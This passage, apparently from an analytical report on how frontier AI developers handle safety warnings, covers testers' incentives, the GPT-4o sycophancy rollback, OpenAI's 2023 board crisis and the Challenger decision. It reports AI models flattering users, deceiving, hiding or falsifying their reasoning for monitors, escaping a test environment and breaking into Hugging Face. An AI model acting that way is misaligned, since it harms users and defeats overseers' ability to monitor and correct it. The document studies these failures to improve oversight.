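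The adviser can give more detail when the two sides' preferences are closer. With no difference, the adviser can report the exact risk. A difference of 0.01 permits seven messages and a difference of 0.05 permits three, while at 0.25 or more no message is credible. A company could narrow this difference by holding executives responsible for missed risks as well as delays, and testers for needless delays as well as missed risks.

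Evidence that the executive can check also helps. Suppose testers can hide their records but not fake them. If a cautious tester shows no records, the executive can assume that they contain nothing alarming. A tester whose records show a moderate risk will therefore produce them so that the executive doesn't assume a lower one. Missing records then suggest an even lower risk, so testers with slightly less worrying records produce theirs too, and so on until almost everyone does. This reasoning holds only if the executive knows that the records exist. If the executive isn't sure whether the test took place, missing records may mean only that nobody ran it.

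Even an adviser who always wants the same thing may be believed when comparing two options. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. The buyer would not believe that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. Likewise, a tester known for worrying about everything might be believed when saying that a model's hacking ability is more alarming than its knowledge of biology. Wolitzky questions how robust this type of result is. If the tester even slightly prefers one ranking, perhaps because it would draw more attention to their speciality, that preference could determine the ranking they give.

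The model assumes that the executive knows exactly how cautious the adviser is. In a real company, the executive is more likely to go by reputation, and will discount warnings from a tester wrongly seen as alarmist as much as those from a tester who really is. The model also ignores that many testers would report what they found because they think lying is wrong.

### Worries that nobody mentions

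The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organizational silence" in 2000 for the widespread withholding of concerns about problems at work. They argued that it often begins with managers who dislike negative feedback. Such managers may also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers therefore keep decisions to themselves and set up few ways for criticism to reach them, so employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

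That article was theoretical, but in 2003 Milliken, Morrison and their colleague Patricia Hewlin published a study based on interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being labeled negatively and damaging relationships they valued. One such occasion was enough for a person to count, so the figure doesn't show what share of concerns go unmentioned. The interviews also took place long before frontier AI developers existed.

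Testers can do a lot of damage by withholding even some of their worries. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that testers notice something worrying in 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the acceptable ones. If they mention every worry, 10 dangerous models reach the executive without a warning, compared with 30 if they mention only half. Mentioning half also removes about 48 false alarms. If a warning always stops a release, that prevents 238 units of loss, but the 20 extra misses add 2,000.

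The executive may not notice the change. When testers mention every worry, a model without a warning has a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous. The chance is 3.2 percent when they mention half their worries and 4.7 percent when they mention a tenth, just below the 5 percent the executive would have assumed without any testers. An executive who thinks the staff speak freely will put the chance at 1.2 percent in all three cases.

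Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, defines psychological safety as a shared belief among team members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for instance by asking for feedback and discussing errors.

An earlier study by Edmondson found that, among eight hospital units, those with better leadership and working relationships recorded more medication errors. She argued that nurses in those units were more willing to report errors. The sample was very small, and those units may really have made more errors. Still, an executive with two evaluation teams shouldn't assume that the team raising fewer concerns is testing the safer models.

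A company could estimate how often testers withhold serious worries by asking them anonymously, after each release, whether they had one they never raised. Legal protection for people who report problems can reduce their fear of being fired, but it does little about their fear of seeming difficult to colleagues.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), one user reported that the model had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication.

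A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in unusual detail how this had happened. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

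OpenAI ran four kinds of check on new versions of its models:

- Offline evaluations put standard sets of questions to the model, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also measured its personality and general usefulness.
- In expert testing, experienced staff spent time talking to the model to judge how it behaved. They informally called this a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop launches.
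- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

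OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update, citing positive signals from users. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28. The restoration took about 24 hours.

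Testers had spoken up, and whoever made the decision knew about their unease, but nobody could tell from "slightly off" what was wrong, how serious it was or how to check. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about how developers train models, estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of measurements to look at before the release. Lambert argues that researchers and engineers instinctively trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. When they have so many numbers, they can easily assume that the numbers cover everything.

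The numbers were also less independent than they looked, because the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the measures in the A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval whether or not it gives better answers, so the fault itself may have caused the users' enthusiasm.

Whether OpenAI should have listened depends on how often its expert testers feel uneasy about sound updates. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 have a serious fault that no test measures, and that the testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is then 25 percent, and good test scores do not lower it because the tests can't detect that fault. If a bad launch is five times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, OpenAI should delay when the chance of a fault is above one in six,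 or about 17 percent, so it should wait in this case. But if the testers feel uneasy about half of the sound updates, the chance of a fault is only about 12 percent, and OpenAI should launch. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to tell which case applies.

OpenAI did change the rule. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Each launch would need explicit approval of the model's behaviour. The company would also add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

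Under this rule, good scores no longer automatically outweigh a tester's unease. OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to be uneasy, or who judges whether their unease is serious enough. Executives will therefore have considerable freedom to make the same choice the next time testers have a vague complaint about a promising update.

### How much the GPT-4o case proves

The public knows about the testers' hunch because it turned out to be right about a product that some 500 million people were using each week. If OpenAI had overruled the hunch and the update had been fine, the company would have had little reason to write about it. People likewise remember the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because the shuttle broke up. In the example above, 18 of the 24 hunches were false alarms, but if OpenAI overruled all 24 and published only its failures, the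 public record would contain at most the other 6, and the testers would appear never to be wrong.

The case shows that experienced people can notice a fault that hundreds of good scores conceal, but it does not support a general rule that they are usually right. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually correct. To find out whether that is true of its testers, a developer would have to record each tester's verdict before every launch and later compare it with what happened, including the launches that went well despite a warning. Letting volunteers try the doubtful updates first would provide some of these outcomes at lower risk.

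Nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the release and what internal reports on sycophancy existed. OpenAI's account covers neither. Georgetown Law also noted at the end of July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

There are some signs that OpenAI kept its promises. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reported the results of sycophancy tests. Deception also became grounds for stopping a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI mostly used deception tests to track progress, but in September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model proved more deceptive than its predecessors.

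The cancellation does not show that the most demanding part of the new rule works. GPT-6.1 Astra had bad scores, so nobody had to decide whether testers' unease should outweigh good ones. A better test would be an update that users liked but OpenAI stopped because of its testers' impressions. Outsiders might never hear of such a decision, since a company has little reason to announce a minor update that it didn't ship.

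### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

By late 2026, some employees were taking much larger worries to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. According to the report, the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

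The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees of frontier companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Researchers and other staff said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

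An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Both spokespeople described what their companies do, but neither addressed the complaint that executives underestimate the danger.

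That complaint is hard to assess. The leaders of both companies evidently know about the general concern, because they have publicly said they are worried. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei had called for slower progress. The employees may mean that executives haven't heard the worst details, that they have heard them but think the staff are exaggerating, or that they agree about the danger but release models anyway. Each problem would need a different remedy, and the report doesn't give enough detail to tell which one the employees mean.

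Anonymity makes the complaint about executives even harder to assess. The sources included people outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many worked at each one or how many made the complaint. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' staff, and those who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. "Many employees" is the sources' own impression of what others think. Readers also can't tell whether a given source had tested the models or only heard about them secondhand. But if most people hesitate to bring bad news even to their own boss, hardly anyone would give it to a reporter on the record.

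A company that wanted to know how common these worries are could survey its whole staff anonymously. The survey should use neutral wording and let people give any probability from 0 to 100 percent, to avoid the faults of Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6. It should also ask those who are worried whether they have told anyone with the power to act, and what happened next.

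## Who decides in practice: informal influence and real authority

Worried employees need to know who has the power to act before they can warn that person, and they may not be able to find out from the written rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both name the people who approve a release, but a busy chief executive may approve whatever a trusted deputy proposes, and a board with the right to dismiss the chief executive may be unable to prevent their return.

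Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, the difference comes from who knows what. A superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one would be a disaster. The superior learns the projects' payoffs with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior knows the payoffs, they pick the project they like best. If only the subordinate knows, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

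Suppose the projects are release plans, each combining a model version, a set of safeguards and a date. The written procedure names the chief executive as the decider every time, but the chief executive has time to understand only one decision in five (*E* = 0.2), while the head of the product team understands four in five (*e* = 0.8). The chief executive then really decides 20 percent of cases. In (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 64 percent, only the product head understands the options, and in effect decides. In the other 16 percent, neither of them understands the options.

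In the model, nothing happens when nobody knows enough, so ignorance is harmless. But a developer with an announced launch date may go ahead anyway, so the 16 percent could be the most dangerous cases.

### Supervision and the reason to find things out

The chief executive could take back control by studying more of the plans, but then the product head has less reason to study them. Learning about a plan takes effort, and the effort is wasted if the chief executive overrules the result. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate keeps investigating until

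(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*),

where *b* is what the subordinate gains from getting their preferred plan and *g*′(*e*) is the cost of becoming slightly more likely to know. If the total cost of investigating is *be*²/2, then *g*′(*e*) is *be*, and the condition reduces to *e* = 1 − *E*. This gives the figures above and shows what happens when the chief executive pays more attention.

| Chief executive knows (*E*) | Product head knows (*e*) | Chief executive decides | Product head decides | Nobody knows |
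|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 4% | 16% |

Whether closer supervision (moving from the top row to the middle one) is worthwhile depends on how far the chief executive and the product head want the same things. Let α be the average value to the chief executive of the product head's favourite plan, as a share of the value of the chief executive's own favourite. The chief executive can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. Closer supervision lowers this from 0.78 to 0.73 if α is 0.9, but raises it from 0.52 to 0.63 if α is 0.5. Before counting the chief executive's time, it is worthwhile when α is below about 0.77.

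Aghion and Tirole distinguish overriding subordinates' judgment from monitoring, where both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement. Closer monitoring makes people behave better. A developer can therefore check strictly whether testers ran the required tests without discouraging them. But if executives routinely override testers' views on which new dangers deserve attention, the testers may stop looking for them.

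The model also implies that subordinates sometimes keep useful information to themselves. Suppose the product head could tell the chief executive something that would make the plans easier to understand. The chief executive would then be more likely to decide. The product head gains from this only if β, the share of their own best outcome they can expect when the chief executive chooses, is greater than *e*. At *e* = 0.8, even a product head who expects 70 percent of that outcome will stay quiet. In the basic model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has no such reason to stay quiet.

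Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions, seeing whose favor colleagues seek, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. That count needs to be corrected for proposals that subordinates drop because they expect rejection. If a chief executive rejects 2 of 50 plans, the product head seems to be in charge. But if the product head had already dropped 10 other plans as hopeless, the chief executive influenced 12 of 60.

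### Reviews for show and decisions by coincidence

Practice can differ from the organization chart because people lack information, but Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed a less innocent reason. Organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and having them brings legitimacy and resources. When a structure doesn't suit the actual work, the organization keeps the structure but lets the work depart from it, which sociologists call decoupling. According to *Institutionalized Organizations*, such organizations also reduce internal coordination and control to preserve their legitimacy, since close inspection would reveal the gap.

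If a developer has decoupled its safety review from its releases, staff hold the meetings and complete the reports, but the same models come out on the same dates whatever the reports contain. Hardly anyone checks whether teams carried out the recommendations. A series of approvals is weak evidence either way, because an effective review would also approve acceptable models. Costly changes caused by the review would be stronger evidence against decoupling. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is such evidence only if the formal review led to it. Decoupling can also hide good work, for example when testers find the required tests useless and quietly run better ones.

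*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organizations with unclear goals, methods their own members poorly understand, and participants who come and go. Universities are its main example. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arrive separately, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to come together. The title compares a meeting to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. In the paper's computer simulations, organizations often reach decisions without solving any problem, because they decide either before a problem comes up or after it has moved to another meeting.

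At frontier developers, the risks discussed in a launch review can depend on timing and on who is available. If a research team has just built a deception detector and wants to use it, deception will probably dominate a review held that week. A more serious cybersecurity weakness may go unmentioned because the one person who understands it is on leave. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance never reached the launch process.

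The garbage can model predicts that similar evidence will lead to different decisions depending on who attends and what else is on the agenda. A developer could test this by giving the same file to two panels, or by comparing decisions made with and without a particular reviewer. If the decisions depend on the evidence regardless of who is present, the model is wrong about that company. The model is too easy to apply in hindsight, because any detailed account of a decision contains coincidences.

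### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. On November 17, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, a phrase quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Greg Brockman lost his position as board chair and resigned from the company the same day.

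The directors had followed the formal process, but their decision was reversed within five days. On November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Sutskever also signed it. Altman was a Microsoft recruit only briefly (Fortune, 2024). By November 22 he had a deal to return to OpenAI, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

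The board's power resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards, but only by doing serious damage. The superior should therefore step in only when leaving things alone would do even more damage. The directors seem to have badly underestimated the damage from stepping in, which could have been the loss of nearly the whole staff.

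In the basic model, a superior who knows enough gets their way. The directors believed they knew enough and made their decision, but still had to give in, so ignorance alone cannot explain their defeat. Herbert Simon's definition of authority, which Aghion and Tirole quote at the start of their article, fits better. Simon held that a boss has authority because workers let the boss choose what they do, but only within limits they accept. OpenAI's employees announced that the dismissal was outside those limits, and Microsoft's offer meant that they risked little by saying so.

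Although the letter was excellent evidence of what the staff would do, it did little to show whether Altman had misled the board. Most signatories knew almost nothing about the directors' reasons. Many also expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ruined that deal. Each new name made signing safer and refusing more conspicuous, so the 700 signatures were far from independent judgements. Toner later told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and that the dismissal was not about AI safety. Fortune (2023) reports that she also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to reinstate Altman.

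Decoupling explains only part of this episode. The directors would not have used their power if they had regarded it as ceremonial, and using it changed the board's membership and led to an outside investigation. But they could not enforce their decision against the wishes of the staff and the main investor. The garbage can model explains some of the timing. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and had not been replaced, and the four votes against Altman would not have been a majority on a board of nine.

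### Sworn testimony about what the board knew

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company. The witnesses were under oath, but they were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and the lawyers questioning them wanted particular answers.

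McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on management keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Part-time directors get most of their information about a company from its chief executive, so Altman partly controlled how much the board knew about him. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey had already described an example, summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board OpenAI ran with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

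The independent directors therefore turned to private sources. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo at their request. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

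One passage of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, had to go before the joint safety board. Sutskever never asked the company lawyer whose opinion was in dispute. He admitted in the deposition that he had thought he knew what happened but knew it only second-hand, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. Murati gave a first-hand account in her own testimony. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony makes the story more credible, but it isn't a second source, because the memo's version also came from her.

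If Hagey's account is right, one sentence in a conversation could have removed a step from the formal process. She reports that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, in a single conversation, and that he did not know where Altman had got that impression. Such checks would be unnecessary if only the person who grants an exemption could announce it, and had to do so in writing.

Secrecy also weakened the board after the dismissal. The directors made Murati interim chief executive but, in Hagey's account, did not tell even her their full reasons, and they said little in public, partly to protect her as their source. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", and the board had no comparable story to offer. Murati herself soon supported Altman's return. When he asked her during those days whether things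 were "directionally good or bad", she texted back, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). The directors had acted on private messages, but felt able to show little of that evidence to the people whose cooperation they needed.

The directors could have asked outside lawyers to check the memo before voting. That would have taken weeks and risked a leak, but it might have given them findings they could publish. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board. It concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require removal. Its full report is not public.

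### The test of GPT-4 in India

According to Hagey, Altman also failed to tell OpenAI's board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to prevent such surprises. Microsoft said in 2023 that it and OpenAI had established the safety board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. It said they had applied the process to several frontier models, including GPT-4.

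Each party has described the test differently, and Microsoft's description has changed. Signs of trouble were public by November 23, 2022, when a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that its chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). When American journalists had similar conversations with the new Bing in February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on earlier models. Even if true, this doesn't establish which model Indian users were talking to two years later.

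In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without waiting for the safety board, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 gave OpenAI's account, which was that it had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. McCauley learned about the test informally, not from Altman's briefings.

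OpenAI's account is plausible, since in June 2023 Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* reported a similar claim about the wider Bing launch. The account also suits OpenAI, because it blames Microsoft for the breach. It does not explain why OpenAI would object to a test but leave its own directors to hear about it by chance.

If Hagey is right about the three enhancements, the safety board had withheld approval from two of them, so it was not just a formality. But Microsoft ran Bing, so it could start a test whether or not the board had met. That power came from controlling the machines, not from knowledge or formal authority. A technical lock, such as a key that OpenAI released only after approval, would have given the board real authority over the test. Without one, the board relied on Microsoft to ask for its approval.

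An innocent explanation is that someone at Microsoft thought a small trial did not count as a release. Staff can easily believe that, especially when they have a product to finish. The reported harm was slight, but the companies lost a chance to learn from users in India, who had complained of hostile replies about three months before similar replies embarrassed Microsoft in America. A proper review would probably have given someone the job of reading those complaints.

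### The people whose job is to raise concerns

Lawsuits and leaks mostly concern unusual events, but several groups of researchers have interviewed staff about their everyday efforts to make AI products more responsible.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published *Owning Ethics* in 2019, based on fieldwork that included interviews with "ethics owners", the people whom technology companies had put in charge of ethics. Ethics owners often had little power over products, so they had to work within beliefs already common in Silicon Valley. Metcalf and colleagues identify three: that the most talented people should decide, that technology can fix most problems, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. Ethics owners fit in easily when they offer engineers a new software tool, but not when they say that the company shouldn't build the product.

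In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues published a study based on semi-structured interviews with 26 industry practitioners. Many described responsible AI work that began only after bad press or other outside pressure. Responsibility was often unclear, and performance measures gave people little credit for the work, so it depended heavily on individuals who cared enough to do it anyway. The interviewees wanted it to be a regular part of product development, with clear ways to escalate problems.

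In 2023, Sanna Ali and three colleagues reported the closest match to Meyer and Rowan's theory. They interviewed about 25 technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into products, and concluded that companies had decoupled their policies from practices and outcomes. Product launches took priority, and ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships these workers relied on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalized backgrounds.

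Reorganizations can quickly erode informal influence. Suppose a reviewer relies on five sympathetic managers, each of whom independently has a 30 percent chance of changing jobs within a year. The chance that all five stay in place is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. A written right to review products would still apply after these moves, but a reviewer without one has to win over the new managers. Reorganizations can also eliminate whole teams. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company dissolved the team in late 2024. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left.

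Even well-connected employees may achieve little alone. In a 2023 study, David Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, and found that even fairly powerful software engineers often could not resolve theirs. They recommended helping engineers build collective power. OpenAI's staff showed that such power can be strong, although they used it to restore a chief executive rather than to stop a product.

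These studies are better evidence of how influence works than of how often it fails. The interviewees were volunteers, most dealt with matters such as fairness or privacy, and few if any were deciding whether a frontier model was too dangerous to release. The studies relied mainly on people who raise concerns, and a product manager might describe the same disputes as needless delays. Nobody checked which concerns were justified. Still, interviewees at many different companies often had to rely on personal goodwill.

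### Using private conversations without depending on them

A developer would lose a lot by forbidding informal influence. An experienced tester can show an executive ten strange conversations with a model and convey a worry that no score reflects. An engineer who notices an agent leaving its test environment should phone whoever can stop it, without waiting for a committee. Informal conversations also expose failures of the formal route. McCauley learned about the test in India through an informal conversation, and Murati discovered the disagreement over the safety board by asking a lawyer.

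But these informal routes serve some people much better than others. Suppose 100 testers each have one serious warning. The 20 who know the chief executive well get 80 percent of their warnings through, while the other 80 get only 10 percent through. The chief executive hears 16 warnings from the well-connected testers and 8 from the rest, who had four times as many to give. The chief executive may then wrongly conclude that the well-connected testers are unusually perceptive. New staff, remote staff and outside contractors are likely to be in the larger group.

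Private influence also leaves little to check later. If a release goes wrong, investigators will find the signed approval but no record of the dinner at which a senior researcher told the chief executive not to worry, so the company can't learn whose informal advice is reliable. Requiring a written note of every conversation would discourage people from speaking frankly. Under a lighter rule, the person who approves a release would briefly list any advice from outside the formal route that affected the decision, and send the list to the formal reviewers before the release. The reviewers could then question a reassurance that rests on a mistake, or look into a warning that had reached only one person.

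## Deadlines, competition and repeated exceptions

A standard can slip a little with every release without anyone proposing to lower it. A list of informal advice can expose one bad reassurance, but not this gradual decline. The best-documented case comes from NASA, whose space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### How damage became normal

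Each shuttle had two booster rockets built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The designers expected hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They worked out that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so they judged the damage acceptable. Later, gas got past a primary ring, and they relied on the secondary ring behind it. In April 1985 gas eroded a secondary ring too, and shuttle flights continued.

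The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in the 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People accept a departure from what they expected, then judge the next departure against the one they accepted. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, reported the damage, and had a technical argument for continuing each time. She rejects the popular story that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

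Small steps of this kind add up quickly. Suppose an organization starts with a 1 percent limit on the risk of disaster, but in practice accepts anything up to 20 percent riskier than the last case it accepted. After ten increases of 20 percent, it accepts a risk of 6.2 percent.

Each safe return also seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable, but it was weak evidence. Even if a damaged ring had a 10 percent chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, seven flights with damage would all return safely 48 percent of the time.

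On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures near or below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. On that flight, gas had leaked badly past the primary rings. NASA managers objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

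Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to show that a launch was safe. Vaughan attributes the change to the NASA managers' demand for the same hard numbers as in any other review. The engineers had few, so the demand put the burden of proof on them.

They had more evidence than they used. They compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when one includes the undamaged flights. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four flights launched below 65°F had damaged rings in the joints between booster segments, compared with 3 of the 19 launched in warmer weather. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be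 among the seven damaged ones is (7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20), or about 0.4 percent.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the data from these 23 flights. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure of these joints was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the launch temperature, and would have been at least 2 percent if NASA had waited until 60°F. With the losses in the earlier example, NASA should have waited, because the estimate for 31°F is above the 4.8 percent threshold for withholding.

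The 13 percent figure is less certain than it looks. It comes from extending a trend to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and the statisticians knew to examine temperature because the shuttle had been lost. But the engineers didn't need a precise figure to justify waiting for a warmer day. A simple count that included the undamaged flights would have strengthened their case considerably.

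### What carries over to AI

Developers could easily repeat the mistake of examining only failures. Suppose an agent tried to leave its test environment in 6 of a company's 60 runs with internet access and 6 of its 600 runs without it. The rate was 10 percent with access and 1 percent without, but internet access would seem irrelevant to staff who reviewed only the 12 runs in which the agent tried to leave.

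A developer that judges each model only against its predecessor can also drift into accepting more risk, as NASA did. If it accepts a small increase each time, the total can become large even though each comparison seemed reassuring. Comparing every new model with a fixed limit as well would make the accumulated change visible.

The analogy has limits. NASA's engineers could compare repeated flights of the same basic design, while an AI developer may change the model, its tools and its uses all at once. When it does, past successes provide even less reassurance than they did for the shuttle. But a developer can often withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, while NASA could not call back a shuttle after launch. This advantage disappears if someone has stolen the model or if it has already broken into another company's systems.

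Some failures have a different cause. NASA's engineers saw the damage and accepted it, but when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to OpenAI underestimating what the model could do. If that is right, staff had failed to look for a danger rather than grown used to one. A rule against accepting repeated anomalies would not have helped, because nobody had recorded any.

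### Testing against a launch date

A launch date can reduce the evidence behind a decision without changing the written standard. Suppose a rushed version of the test in the earlier example misses 60 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent. A model that passes the rushed test has a 3.4 percent chance of being dangerous, which is still below the 4.8 percent threshold, so the developer can release it and follow its rule exactly. But the expected loss per model has risen from about 1.5 to 3.5 units. The extra testing is worth doing if it adds less than 2 units of loss, but a team with a fixed date may never make that comparison.

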